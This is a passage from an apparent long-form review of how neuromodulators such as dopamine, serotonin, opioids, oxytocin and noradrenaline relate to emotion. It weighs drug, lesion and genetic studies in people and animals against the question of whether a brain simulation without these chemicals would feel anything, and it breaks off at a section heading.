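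Oxytocin, which influences birth, breastfeeding, bonding and anxiety, spreads in several ways. *Navigating Central Oxytocin Transport* (Parmaksiz and Kim, 2024) describes how neurons in the hypothalamus make and release it. Some of their fibres carry it to regions including the amygdala and the brainstem. The neurons' cell bodies and dendrites, the branches that receive input, release most of the oxytocin in the brain. This oxytocin acts on nearby cells, and some of it seeps into the cerebrospinal fluid. Other fibres run to the pituitary gland and release oxytocin into the blood, but the blood-brain barrier limits how much gets back into the brain.

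Researchers disagree about whether oxytocin in the cerebrospinal fluid does anything. Cells typically respond to concentrations between 1 and 100 nanomolar, but the fluid contains only picomolar amounts, roughly a thousandth as much or less. If half of the receptors are occupied at 1 nanomolar, only about 1% would be occupied at 10 picomolar. Sceptics add that enzymes and barriers in the tissue keep oxytocin from travelling far.

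Parmaksiz and Kim give reasons to keep the question open. The sampling probes recover only about 10% of the oxytocin, so the true level may be higher. Some oxytocin receptors work in pairs, and these may respond to concentrations about a thousand times lower than single receptors need. In 2022, Nakamura and colleagues applied chemically tagged oxytocin to brain slices and found sites in the hippocampus that bind it at low concentrations. But they supplied the oxytocin themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that naturally released oxytocin reaches those sites. Current sensors can't resolve this either, because they detect nanomolar concentrations and the disputed ones are picomolar. Zheng and colleagues' measurement of 0.78 micrometres is of little help here, because they looked at the seconds after a burst and not at what accumulates in the fluid over hours.

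If the fluid does carry an effective signal, it does so by flowing, because diffusion would be too slow over such distances. Oxytocin, a peptide, is larger than dopamine and diffuses more slowly. A simulation could represent the flow with a few compartments and the rates at which oxytocin passes between them.

A single oxytocin level for the whole body would not be enough, however, because oxytocin neurons can release the peptide from their dendrites without releasing it into the blood. The hormone alpha-MSH increases their release in the brain but makes them less likely to fire, which reduces release into the blood. Oxytocin also peaks at different times in the brain and the blood during breastfeeding, though Parmaksiz and Kim disagree with De-Miguel and colleagues about which peak comes first. Release can also decline locally. Zheng and colleagues found that, under prolonged stimulation,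 oxytocin release sites in the hypothalamus replaced about 19 packets per thousand pulses, while those in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region important for reward, replaced about one.

Hormones such as cortisol travel further than other chemical signals in the brain, but their transport may be easier to model. The blood mixes them thoroughly, so a simulation can use one concentration for the whole circulation. It is harder to determine how much passes into each brain region and which cells have the receptors.

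### Evidence from the worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped nearly all of its synapses, so it is the best animal for studying how much a wiring diagram misses. In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley and colleagues (2016) used data on gene activity to link the neurons that make monoamines, and some that make peptides, to the neurons with matching receptors. These links overlapped very little with the synapses. The monoamine network was star-shaped, with a few neurons broadcasting to many others. The peptide network mapped in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mentioned earlier, was denser and less centralised than the monoamine network.

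Both maps show which signals are possible. A neuron with a matching receptor could respond to a chemical, but enough of the chemical may never reach it. The peptide map also depends on an assumption about how far peptides travel, and it has versions for short and long ranges.

Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured the signals directly. They used light to activate neurons one at a time while recording calcium, a sign of activity, across the worm's head, and collected data on 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals differed from the predictions of a model based on the anatomy. To find out why, they repeated the experiment in mutant worms with a defect in releasing the vesicles that carry peptides. They found that some signals depended on this release. Several of these took less than a second, often between neurons with no direct synapse.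 The measured atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

This is the most direct evidence that a connectome alone gives the wrong dynamics. However, peptides explain only part of the mismatch. A connectome also leaves out how strong each synapse is and often whether it excites or inhibits, so a model of an animal without peptides could still fail.

The worm's small size also matters. In one second, a molecule that diffuses as fast as dopamine moves about 40 micrometres, which is a large part of the way across a worm's head. In a human brain, the same distance spans only two or three cell bodies. Diffusion may therefore spread chemicals in the worm where a human brain has to rely on long fibres and moving fluids.

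### When a local concentration could stand in for diffusion

The obvious shortcut is to divide the brain into boxes and keep one concentration for each chemical in each box. Release from nearby fibres raises the concentration, uptake lowers it, and every cell in the box responds according to its receptors. If the boxes are small enough and exchange chemicals with their neighbours, this is how a computer solves the diffusion equation. Ejdrup and colleagues used boxes 1 micrometre wide and found that finer ones changed most of the concentrations by less than 2%. A human brain would need about a million billion boxes of that size, so the practical question is how much larger they could be.

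Large boxes cause errors because receptor occupancy isn't proportional to concentration. Suppose a receptor's occupancy is C/(C + 10), where C is the dopamine concentration in nanomolar, so that it is half occupied at 10 nanomolar. If half of a box contains no dopamine and the other half contains 100 nanomolar, the average concentration is 50 nanomolar and the formula gives an occupancy of 83%. But the receptors in the empty half are unoccupied and those in the other half are 91% occupied, so the true average is 45%. Wiencke and colleagues warn about this error.

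Uneven concentrations within a box matter less for slow receptors. In the model by Ejdrup and colleagues, D2 receptors took at least five seconds to settle after a burst, and a full second without firing lowered their occupancy only from 55% to 45%. If the hot spots keep moving, so that every receptor gets much the same amount over a few seconds, a slow receptor's occupancy reflects the average concentration and the box gives nearly the right answer. D1 receptors followed the concentration with a delay of about 50 milliseconds, so they would need smaller boxes or a separate rule for cells close to a release site. The model assumes these receptor speeds, and Wiencke and colleagues note that D2 receptors may be faster than modellers once thought.

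A box is therefore a reasonable substitute where release is fairly even, the receptors are slow and the effect lasts for seconds or more. Moods and other long-lasting states, including the aggression that peptides help to sustain in mice, may often meet these conditions. A box is a poor substitute where a few fibres fire in a burst, or where neighbouring cells have receptors at very different distances from the release sites. A single value for the whole brain would almost always be wrong for a monoamine.

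Even if a simulation gets the neural activity right, someone who thinks that diffusion itself is part of feeling could object that the simulation only represents concentrations as numbers, so no chemical actually spreads. This objection is harder to defend for monoamines if the idea is that a shared chemical medium unites the brain, because monoamines diffuse only short distances. Dopamine released in the striatum never reaches the amygdala by diffusion, and separate branches of fibre supply the two regions. Carvalho and Damasio's version avoids this problem because it depends on the body's chemicals touching the exposed nerve fibres that monitor the body, and diffusion over a few micrometres is enough for that.

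## What drugs that block or raise a neuromodulator do to feelings

The most direct evidence on feelings comes from giving volunteers a drug and asking them what they feel. Changing a neuromodulator often alters people's choices, pupils or facial muscles without a matching change in the feelings they report. When the reports do change, the change is usually small, with LSD as the main exception.

Most of these studies compare a drug with a placebo, an inactive pill that looks the same. In a crossover study, each person takes both on different days. In a double-blind study, neither the volunteers nor the staff know which pill is which until the study ends.

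### Dopamine and the enjoyment of music

In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) played music to 27 healthy people in three double-blind sessions. In one session they took levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. In another they took risperidone, an antipsychotic that blocks dopamine receptors, and in the third a placebo. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased their pleasure in the music and their motivation to hear it, while risperidone reduced both. The Sant Pau Research Institute reports that people were also willing to spend more on music after levodopa than after risperidone.

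Risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors, and levodopa, which raises dopamine, had opposite effects on musical pleasure in the same people. This is good evidence that dopamine contributes to that pleasure. However, risperidone also blocks serotonin 2A receptors, which affect how meaningful music feels, so some of its effect may not involve dopamine. Levodopa's effect is harder to explain without dopamine. Still, "we cannot conclude that taking dopamine will increase your musical pleasure," Laura Ferreri told PsyPost in *Listening to the music you love*, because the aim was to identify a mechanism.

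The result was unexpected. According to a summary by ICREA, a Catalan research institution, dopamine has a clear role in motivation in animals, but its role in pleasure is disputed, and researchers mainly attribute pleasure to opioids. Wanting and liking may be harder to separate in music. Mallik, Chanda and Levitin (2017), in *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids*, point out that a listener keeps anticipating the next phrase while enjoying the present one. Dopamine might therefore increase pleasure by strengthening the anticipation.

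### Opioids, music and social warmth

Mallik, Chanda and Levitin tested the role of opioids in musical pleasure using naltrexone, an addiction drug that blocks opioid receptors. Four of the 21 participants withdrew after bad reactions to the drug, and the researchers excluded two more because equipment failed. The other 15 took 50 milligrams of naltrexone on one day and a placebo on another, a week apart. Each time, they listened to two favourite pieces of music and two emotionally neutral ones, and moved a slider to show their pleasure from moment to moment.

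Participants rated their favourite songs an average of 6.33 out of 10 on the placebo and 5.78 on naltrexone, a gap half as large as the typical spread in scores (d = 0.50). On naltrexone, the muscles for smiling and frowning were both less active during these songs, which Mallik and colleagues take as a sign that the drug dulls negative emotions as well as positive ones. Digital Trends quotes one participant as saying of a song, "It sounds pretty, but it's not doing anything for me."

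The figures don't support McGill University's announcement that people's favourite songs no longer gave them pleasure on naltrexone. Neutral music scored 3.29 on the placebo and 2.92 on naltrexone, so the advantage of a favourite over a neutral piece shrank only from 3.04 points to 2.86. The statistics are also fragile. The t-test gave a value of 1.72, which passes the usual threshold for significance only if the researchers rule out in advance that naltrexone might increase pleasure, although a second test gave a much stronger result. For neutral music, the printed averages show activity in the smiling muscle rising from 58.76 on the placebo to 76.03 on naltrexone, which contradicts the fall described in the text.

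Some of the pleasure may have survived because the blockade was partial. Mallik and colleagues say that their dose blocks up to 80% of the mu-opioid receptors, the type most closely linked to pleasure. Naltrexone competes with the brain's own opioids for these receptors. In the occupancy formula from the previous section, let C be the concentration of a natural opioid and K the concentration that half fills its receptors. A dose of blocker that would fill 80% of the receptors by itself changes C / (C + K) to

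C / (C + 5K)

When C equals K, occupancy falls from 50% to 17%. When C is ten times K, as it might be close to a release site, occupancy falls only from 91% to 67%. An intense burst of natural opioids could therefore still occupy most of the receptors.

Later studies with naltrexone did not find the drop in pleasure. Laeng and colleagues (2021), in *'Defrosting' music chills with naltrexone*, gave the same dose to a larger group of 49 people, who rated the music by moving their eyes along a scale. Naltrexone didn't change the ratings, but it reduced the widening of the pupils that accompanies musical chills. Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2023), in *The role of opioid transmission in music‐induced pleasure*, gave 21 people naltrexone in one session and oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, in another. Neither drug changed reported pleasure or the number of chills, although bodily responses did change.

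A crossover study needs roughly 34 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.50. Mas-Herrero and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that large, but Laeng and colleagues would probably have detected it. The true effect of blocking opioids on musical pleasure is probably smaller than the original estimate, and it may be zero at this dose.

*Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* (2025) reports evidence from brain scans, without a blocking drug. Volunteers received a radioactive tracer that attaches to mu-opioid receptors. More of it attached while they listened to music they enjoyed than during a neutral baseline, and the amount in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, was associated with the number of chills. The paper links this to opioid release. But Mallik and colleagues describe earlier scanning studies of sadness in which researchers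 interpreted an increase in available receptors as a decrease in opioid signalling. The scans suggest that opioid signalling changes in response to music, but they don't establish whether it rises or falls, or whether the pleasure depends on it.

Opioids may also contribute to the warmth people feel when they are close to others. Inagaki, Hazlett and Andreescu (2019), in *Naltrexone alters responses to social and physical warmth*, randomly assigned 80 people to naltrexone or a placebo and measured their responses to physical warmth and to social warmth, the experience of feeling connected to others. Both kinds of warmth increased activity in the ventral striatum and the middle insula, a region involved in sensing the body. Naltrexone reduced this activity and removed the link between how connected people felt and how strongly their brains responded.

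These results are mainly about brain activity, and a weaker response in the striatum isn't the same as feeling less close to someone. The lack of a link between brain activity and feelings even suggests that activity in these regions is a poor guide to what a person on naltrexone feels.

### Antidepressants and emotional blunting

Some people who take antidepressants say that they no longer feel very sad but can't feel much joy either. Psychiatrists call this emotional blunting. In 2017, Guy Goodwin and colleagues published a survey of 669 people taking antidepressants for depression, and 46% of them reported some blunting. But depression can also flatten feelings, and the people who reported more blunting tended to be more depressed, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the blunting the drugs caused.

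Langley, Armand and colleagues avoided this problem by studying people who weren't depressed (*Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, 2023). Escitalopram is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), a drug that stops transporters from removing serotonin. Thirty-two volunteers took 20 milligrams a day and 34 took a placebo, for an average of 26 days. They then played games that required learning which choices tended to bring a reward.

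The main measure was reinforcement sensitivity, or how strongly past rewards and punishments influence a choice. It works much like β in the softmax rule that Doya used. The escitalopram group scored 2.77 lower in one game, with a 90% range of 0.40 to 5.29. If the score fell by that much from 5, the chance of picking the better option in the earlier example would fall from 92% to 75%. In a second game, people on escitalopram were less inclined to repeat a choice that had just brought a reward. Agreement between the two games makes the finding more convincing, although ordinary scores on the first game, such as the number of errors, showed no difference.

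Langley and colleagues suggest that lower sensitivity may explain the blunting that patients describe, but their questionnaires give this little support. These covered depression, anxiety and other traits, and the only difference that appeared after starting the drug was greater difficulty in reaching orgasm (d = 0.68). The researchers wonder whether this reflects reduced pleasure, but they call the idea speculative, since SSRIs could affect orgasm in other ways. The experiment therefore shows that the drug blunted people's choices, and any blunting of feeling has to be inferred from that.

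The blinding was also imperfect. At the end, 53% of the escitalopram group believed they had taken the drug, compared with 16% of the placebo group. Expectation is unlikely to explain a subtle change in how people learn from rewards, but it could easily have influenced their answers about sexual function.

*Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (2025) reports a brain-imaging study with the same dose and a nearly identical design, probably in many of the same volunteers. The 32 people on escitalopram learned less from punishment than the 32 on a placebo. But Langley and colleagues cite a study in which people who took an SSRI for about a week learned more from punishment and less from reward. The direction of the effect on learning is therefore uncertain, and how it feels is a separate question.

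A single dose of the SSRI escitalopram caused no significant change in most of the moods that healthy volunteers reported (Skandali, Rowe and colleagues, 2018, *Dissociable effects of acute SSRI (escitalopram) on executive, learning and emotional functions*). The drug made them feel more excited, but this had worn off by the end of the session. It still made them worse at learning when the feedback was unreliable.

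According to Langley and colleagues, a meta-analysis found that serotonin concentrations fall during the first week on an SSRI and rise over the next two, with some variation between brain regions. They add that nobody can reliably measure the serotonin between cells in a living person without an invasive procedure. They also cite work in which lowering serotonin made people less sensitive to reward, much as three weeks on an SSRI seems to do. It would therefore be too simple to treat an SSRI as a drug that raises serotonin, which is another reason to doubt that a single serotonin setting could replace the chemical in a simulation.

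### A day with less serotonin

Researchers can lower serotonin for a few hours through diet, because the brain makes it from tryptophan, an amino acid in food. Volunteers fast overnight, then drink a mix of other amino acids without tryptophan. These amino acids compete with tryptophan for the transporter that carries it into the brain. *A Comprehensive Review of Nutritional Influences on the Serotonergic System* (2025) reports that serotonin production falls by up to 90%.

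Most healthy people don't feel worse that afternoon, as they would if mood simply followed serotonin. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Ruhé and colleagues combined the results of 32 such studies, with 566 healthy volunteers. According to *The serotonin theory of depression* (2022), the crossover studies of people with no family history of depression gave a change in mood of −0.19, on a scale much like d, with a 95% range from −0.43 to 0.05. These figures are compatible with either a small drop or no effect. Studies that compared separate groups gave −0.63, with a range too wide to be informative, and leaving out one unusual study changed this to +0.16.

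Ruhé and colleagues also examined drinks that lower dopamine and noradrenaline by leaving out the amino acids the brain needs to make them. These drinks barely changed healthy people's mood either.

*The serotonin theory of depression* adds ten later tryptophan studies, with 407 volunteers in total, which again found no effect. It reports weak evidence, from just 75 people, of lower mood in people with a family history of depression, and notes that nobody had published a systematic review of these experiments since 2007.

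People who have recovered from depression sometimes react differently. The nutrition review describes 20 recovered people who had previously responded well to SSRIs. Their depressive symptoms temporarily returned after they drank a 100-gram amino acid mixture designed to cut tryptophan by 90%. A 50-gram drink had little of this effect. The women reacted more strongly than the men.

Because these relapses depended on dose, they are hard to dismiss as a reaction to an unpleasant drink. They show that a change in serotonin can bring back feelings of sadness in some people. But several studies in the meta-analysis included patients who were still taking antidepressants, and in those patients the drink may have undone the drug's effect rather than removed something that everyone's mood requires. Past depression may also have left the brain less able to cope with a shortage of serotonin.

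The healthy volunteers' stable mood is limited evidence that emotion can occur without serotonin. Their serotonin production falls by up to 90%, but their neurons continue to release stored serotonin, and the shortage ends within a day. A simulation that omitted serotonin would have none for as long as it ran. The volunteers' stable mood does count against the simpler idea that mood directly reflects the amount of serotonin in the brain and could be predicted from that amount alone.

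### LSD and the sense that something matters

One kind of serotonin receptor, the 2A receptor, strongly affects how significant things feel. LSD activates this receptor and several others, and people who take it often find ordinary things profound. In *The fabric of meaning and subjective effects in LSD-induced states*, Preller, Herdener and colleagues (2017) tested whether the 2A receptor is responsible. IBTimes UK reported that 22 people took part, under a placebo, LSD, and LSD with ketanserin, which blocks the 2A receptor.

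Before the experiment, the volunteers said which songs were particularly meaningful to them, and then they rated songs in each condition. On LSD, they were more likely to find meaning in songs that had meant nothing to them. Ketanserin prevented this change and fully blocked LSD's general effects on how people felt. The music was the same each time, so the added meaning must have come from the listener's brain.

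Expectation is a serious concern in LSD studies because most people can tell when they have taken the drug. The ketanserin condition helps address this. If expectation were enough, people who took LSD and expected a profound experience should have one even after taking ketanserin. *Acute dose-dependent effects of lysergic acid diethylamide* reports a similar result at a higher dose. When volunteers took ketanserin an hour before 200 micrograms of LSD, the experience was about as strong as one from 25 micrograms. When asked later what they had taken, they either identified the combination or mistook it for a low dose of LSD, but never for a high one.

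Ketanserin can also shorten an LSD experience that has begun. In *Ketanserin Reverses the Acute Response to LSD*, volunteers felt LSD's effects for 3.5 hours on average when they took ketanserin after it, compared with 8.5 hours when they took a placebo. The peak was about as strong either way. The altered feelings apparently don't last long unless the receptors stay active.

Preller and colleagues' experiment shows that activating the 2A receptor can create a feeling of significance, but it doesn't show that ordinary significance depends on that receptor. To test this, researchers would need to give people ketanserin without LSD and see whether their favourite songs stopped mattering to them. The University of Zurich's account of the research, *LSD and Brain*, suggests that the 2A receptor generates new meaning, while dopamine may regulate the relevance of things that people already consider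 important. A simulation without serotonin might therefore keep its attachment to an old song but find it harder to become attached to a new one. That is a guess, but modellers can already test parts of it because some whole-brain simulations include LSD's effects on the 2A receptor.

### Adrenaline and the racing heart

Unlike the experiments above, Schachter and Singer's targeted the body rather than the brain. They used adrenaline, which makes the heart pound but mostly does not enter the brain. Schachter and Singer, whose work LeDoux and Brown draw on, thought arousal feels much the same in every emotion, so people use their surroundings to decide whether they are happy or angry.

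*Understanding Emotions* recounts that the 185 men in the 1962 experiment believed they were getting a harmless vitamin injection as part of a study of eyesight. Some got adrenaline and others got salt water. Schachter and Singer told some of the men who got adrenaline what it would do to them, and told others either nothing or to expect irrelevant symptoms such as itching. Each man then waited with an actor, who either fooled about cheerfully or became increasingly angry. Schachter and Singer predicted that men with no explanation for their pounding heart would take on the actor's mood.

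The results only partly fitted the prediction. With the cheerful actor, men who didn't know why they were aroused reported better moods than men who did. But their moods were not significantly better than those of men given salt water, who had no artificial arousal to explain. With the angry actor, even the uninformed men described themselves as more happy than angry on average, perhaps because they didn't want to complain to the experimenters.

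In 1979 two attempts to repeat the main finding failed. Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo gave people adrenaline and put them with a cheerful actor, but the unexplained arousal didn't make them more cheerful. Christina Maslach produced arousal by hypnotic suggestion and found that people tended to interpret it negatively whatever the actor's mood. Unexplained arousal seems to feel somewhat unpleasant from the start, so people can't interpret it as just any emotion.

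This is a problem for the strongest versions of the cognitive account, in which a concept or label mostly determines the emotion. LeDoux and Brown can accept it more easily than Schachter could, because in their theory bodily signals are not neutral and help to shape an emotion. A simulated burst of adrenaline would therefore not supply a whole emotion, and a modeller who included the hormone would still need to represent the body it acts on and the brain that senses the result.

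### What a drug does to the spread of a chemical

A pill reaches every brain region through the blood, while neurons release the brain's own chemicals at particular places and times. In the experiments described earlier, serotonin had opposite effects in two connected regions. A drug that raised or lowered it in both might therefore leave a person feeling much the same, even if each effect mattered a lot. So when a pill doesn't change how people feel, we can't rule out that the chemical plays a large role in a particular circuit.

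Drugs are also a poor test of whether diffusion itself is part of feeling, because they mostly change how active the receptors are. Naltrexone, for example, leaves the brain's opioids free to drift through the fluid but stops many receptors from responding to them. If naltrexone does reduce pleasure, then drifting opioids aren't enough to maintain it. LSD, by contrast, reaches the 2A receptors from the blood and increases the feeling of significance without the brain's usual pattern of serotonin release.

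Both cases suggest that a chemical's effects on neurons matter more than how it reaches them. But LSD also has to diffuse through the fluid to reach a receptor, and the volunteer's own serotonin keeps diffusing throughout the experiment. Someone who thinks diffusion is part of feeling could therefore object that neither drug removed it.

To answer them, researchers would have to carry out the earlier thought experiment, in which the chemical is gone and devices activate its receptors instead. No one has done this in people. Biologists can use light to control some receptors in animals, which might make a crude version possible in a small brain region, but a mouse couldn't report whether anything felt different.

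## Emotion and motivation in people and animals that lack a neuromodulator

No drug in those studies completely removed a neuromodulator. Genetic mutations and toxins come much closer, and a few people are born unable to make one or more neuromodulators. Their brains are a better guide to a simulation without neuromodulators than the brain of a volunteer on naltrexone, although each lacks only some neuromodulators.

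### Mice without dopamine

Neurons make dopamine in two steps. The enzyme tyrosine hydroxylase produces levodopa, and a second enzyme turns it into dopamine. Some neurons then use a third enzyme to turn dopamine into noradrenaline.

In *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, Zhou and Palmiter (1995) inactivated the gene for the first enzyme needed to make dopamine and noradrenaline. They then restored the gene in the cells that make noradrenaline, so the mice lacked only dopamine. The mice were born in the expected numbers, but a few weeks later they hardly moved and stopped feeding. The review *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* reports that, without treatment, these mice die at about three weeks old.

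The neurons that normally make dopamine survived, and their fibres looked normal. Within minutes of a levodopa injection, the mice became more active than ordinary mice and ate more. According to the review, restoring dopamine in the striatum to 10% of its usual level is enough for normal feeding. The wiring for eating had therefore developed without dopamine, but the mice barely used it until dopamine was restored. A simulation built from a perfect connectome could have the same problem, and its wiring diagram would not reveal it.

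Mice without dopamine seem to want nothing, but they can still tell pleasant tastes from bland ones. In *Reward without dopamine*, Cannon and Palmiter (2003) counted licks and found that these mice preferred both sucrose and saccharin. Saccharin is sweet but has practically no calories, so the mice were probably responding to the taste.

Mice that lack dopamine can still learn about rewards. In *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), Siobhan Robinson and colleagues gave these mice caffeine to get them moving and let them look for food in a T-shaped maze. The next day, the mice received levodopa and showed that they knew where the food was, although their brains had contained no dopamine when they learned it. In *Morphine reward in dopamine deficient mice*, the mice came to prefer a place they associated with morphine, as long as they had caffeine or levodopa when tested.

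These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine carries the prediction error and that a learner without dopamine would acquire no new preferences. The brain must have another way to learn at least where rewards are. A simulation without dopamine might keep that ability if its synapses could still change.

However, caffeine didn't restore everything. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) offered the mice two levers, one of which delivered food. Mice on levodopa learned to press the food lever as well as ordinary mice did, but mice on caffeine showed no preference for it. Untreated mice would not do the task.

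Caffeine works mainly by blocking receptors for adenosine, a chemical that opposes some of dopamine's effects in the striatum. The maze result is therefore modest evidence that something else can perform part of dopamine's function, as functionalists would expect. The lever result suggests that a crude substitute may restore movement and appetite but not the ability to work for a reward.

### Wanting without liking, and liking without wanting

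For years many neuroscientists thought dopamine produced pleasure. Roy Wise, who developed this idea, wrote that when a drug blocks dopamine, "all of life's pleasures" lose their power to arouse an animal. He later withdrew the claim. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson at the University of Michigan ran the experiments that did the most to undermine it.

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy dopamine neurons in rats, removing up to 99% of the dopamine in the striatum, including the nucleus accumbens. Rats in this condition starve beside a full dish unless someone feeds them. They can still walk, chew and swallow, so paralysis doesn't explain why they don't eat.

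Such a rat won't eat on its own, so to find out whether it still enjoys sugar, an experimenter infuses a solution directly into its mouth and films its face. Sweet tastes make a rat lick its lips, and bitter ones make it gape. Human infants, apes and monkeys react similarly. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, compare the method to the way parents judge whether a baby likes its food.

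The rats without dopamine reacted normally to sucrose and to bitter quinine. Berridge and Robinson then trained them to associate a sweet taste with illness, and the rats began to gape at it. Diazepam, a tranquilliser that strengthens the effect of GABA, made the rats like sweetness more, as it does in ordinary rats.

Animals and infants with no working forebrain also make some of these faces, so licking the lips could be a simple reflex. The training matters because a fixed reflex to sugar would not turn into disgust after an illness. The rats' brains were still evaluating the taste and could revise the evaluation. The method can't show whether a rat feels the pleasure that its face suggests.

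Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is necessary for wanting a reward but not for liking it. Incentive salience is their term for the wanting process, which makes a reward, or a cue that predicts one, attractive enough to pursue. In *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher “Wanting” But Not “Liking” for Sweet Rewards*, Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003) reported a matching result from raising dopamine. Mice with a mutation that leaves more dopamine around the synapses showed more wanting for sweet food, but their faces didn't show more liking.

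Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks when they mean processes inferred from behaviour, because neither has to be conscious. They describe a study in which cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a very low dose of cocaine. The users said both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they kept choosing the cocaine.

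Later work on the mice casts doubt on the claim that they lose all wanting. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, mice that had gone 72 hours without levodopa began eating about as often as normal mice and ate for about as long. They had soft food because hard pellets are difficult for them. They ate much less in total, so part of the problem may be difficulty eating rather than a lack of wanting.

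The rat experiments are also in some tension with the music study in which levodopa increased people's pleasure. If dopamine increases pleasure by strengthening anticipation, it might matter little to simple pleasures such as the taste of sugar water, which are the only kind the rat experiments tested.

### Opioids and small regions for pleasure

If dopamine doesn't produce liking, the brain's own opioids are the obvious candidate. Researchers have mapped their effects by injecting tiny amounts of an opioid drug at different points in rats' brains and watching how the rats reacted to sugar. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that the drug tripled the number of liking reactions when injected into one part of the nucleus accumbens, about a cubic millimetre in volume. The drug reduced those reactions when injected a little further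 back, and had no effect on liking elsewhere in the area tested.

The injections increased eating at every site, to between two and eight times the usual amount. Opioids therefore increase wanting as well as liking, so it is too simple to assign wanting to dopamine and liking to opioids. A simulation would also need to model where in the nucleus accumbens opioids act. If it used one opioid level for the whole region, the increase in liking at the front and the reduction at the back could partly cancel out.

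Berridge has called the circuit for liking small and fragile. The wanting system is larger and more robust, and his review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that this difference may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

These injections show that opioids can increase liking, but not that liking stops without them. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* maps a region beside the accumbens where an opioid drug, the peptide orexin and muscimol all increase liking. Muscimol imitates GABA, one of the brain's main fast transmitters, and diazepam also works through GABA. Since fast transmission can increase liking too, a simulation without opioids might still have some liking. In humans, naltrexone's weak and inconsistent effects on musical pleasure also suggest this, though naltrexone never blocks every opioid receptor.

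### Apathy in Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease gradually lose the midbrain neurons that make dopamine and, unlike rats, can describe how the loss affects them. Many become apathetic. *Barriers and facilitators to diagnosing and managing apathy in Parkinson’s disease* gives prevalence estimates ranging from 17% to 70%, and attributes the wide range to disagreement about how to diagnose apathy.

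Robinson and Berridge report that patients in two studies gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate or vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about rewards in general. These patients are the closest human parallel to the rats that would not seek sugar but licked their lips when they tasted it. Their ratings are stronger evidence about feeling than the rats' lip-licking, because the patients said how pleasant the taste was.

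But when researchers ask about life in general, many patients say they enjoy things less. *Apathy-Related Symptoms Appear Early in Parkinson's Disease* assessed 120 people. About one in five of those with mild disease were apathetic, and the proportion was twice as high in moderate disease. Loss of pleasure was more common than apathy. At least 41% of people with mild disease reported it, and it increased with severity even after the researchers adjusted for whether people could still get around independently.

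The two findings may be compatible. Someone who no longer wants to go dancing stops going, and then truthfully reports less pleasure from dancing, even though they might enjoy it as much as ever if they went. The milkshake studies avoid this problem by giving people the reward directly. But Parkinson's disease also damages noradrenaline and serotonin neurons, and milkshakes are a narrow test of pleasure. Some patients may have lost the ability to enjoy more complicated things.

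An apathetic person's behaviour is also a poor guide to how that person feels. *Associations between different dimensions of social cognition and apathy* compared the answers of 40 patients with those of their spouses. The patients' own answers indicated moderate to severe apathy in 15% of them, while their spouses' answers indicated it in 32.5%. Within couples, the ratings agreed no better than chance. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was −0.126. For the answers about emotional sensitivity, it was only 0.167.

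Either the patients misjudged themselves or their spouses misread them, and both are possible in an illness that stiffens the face. If people can't reliably tell how apathetic their own spouse feels, we should be cautious about judging what a motionless mouse or simulated person feels. Detailed descriptions by patients would help, but researchers have collected very few. The paper on barriers to diagnosis mentions a review that found just one earlier study based on interviews or similar methods.

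### People who make no noradrenaline

A very small number of people lack dopamine beta-hydroxylase, the enzyme that turns dopamine into noradrenaline. Senard and Rouet (2006), in *Dopamine beta-hydroxylase deficiency*, report that these patients have no noradrenaline or adrenaline in their blood, and raised dopamine. Neurons in the brain use the same enzyme, so these people's brains presumably have no noradrenaline either.

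People with dopamine beta-hydroxylase deficiency cannot make norepinephrine. Their main symptom is a sharp drop in blood pressure when they stand up, which makes them faint. *Phenotypes and Genotypes of Inherited Disorders of Biogenic Amine Neurotransmitter Metabolism* counts 25 known patients from 20 families and lists normal cognitive development among the common features. This is surprising because norepinephrine reaches most of the brain and is thought to control arousal, attention and alarm.

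Doctors can treat the condition with L-DOPS, which the body turns into noradrenaline by another route. But *Repetitive syncope in a newborn leading to pacemaker implantation* notes that diagnosis usually comes in adolescence or early adulthood. Most of these patients therefore grew up without noradrenaline. Someone would probably have noticed if they couldn't feel alarmed at all, but doctors trying to explain the fainting could easily have missed a moderate dulling of fear, which normal cognitive development doesn't rule out.

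The patients' noradrenaline neurons also probably stay active. These neurons still make dopamine, and without the enzyme that converts it to noradrenaline, they can release dopamine instead. Dopamine can weakly activate some noradrenaline receptors. A simulation that deleted noradrenaline would have no such replacement unless the modeller added one.

According to LeDoux and Brown's theory, fear should survive the loss of noradrenaline but might feel weaker. The evidence from these patients is consistent with that. It is harder to reconcile with the theory that every emotion requires noradrenaline, because we would then expect the patients to have a far more obvious emotional disorder.

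### Children with little dopamine or serotonin

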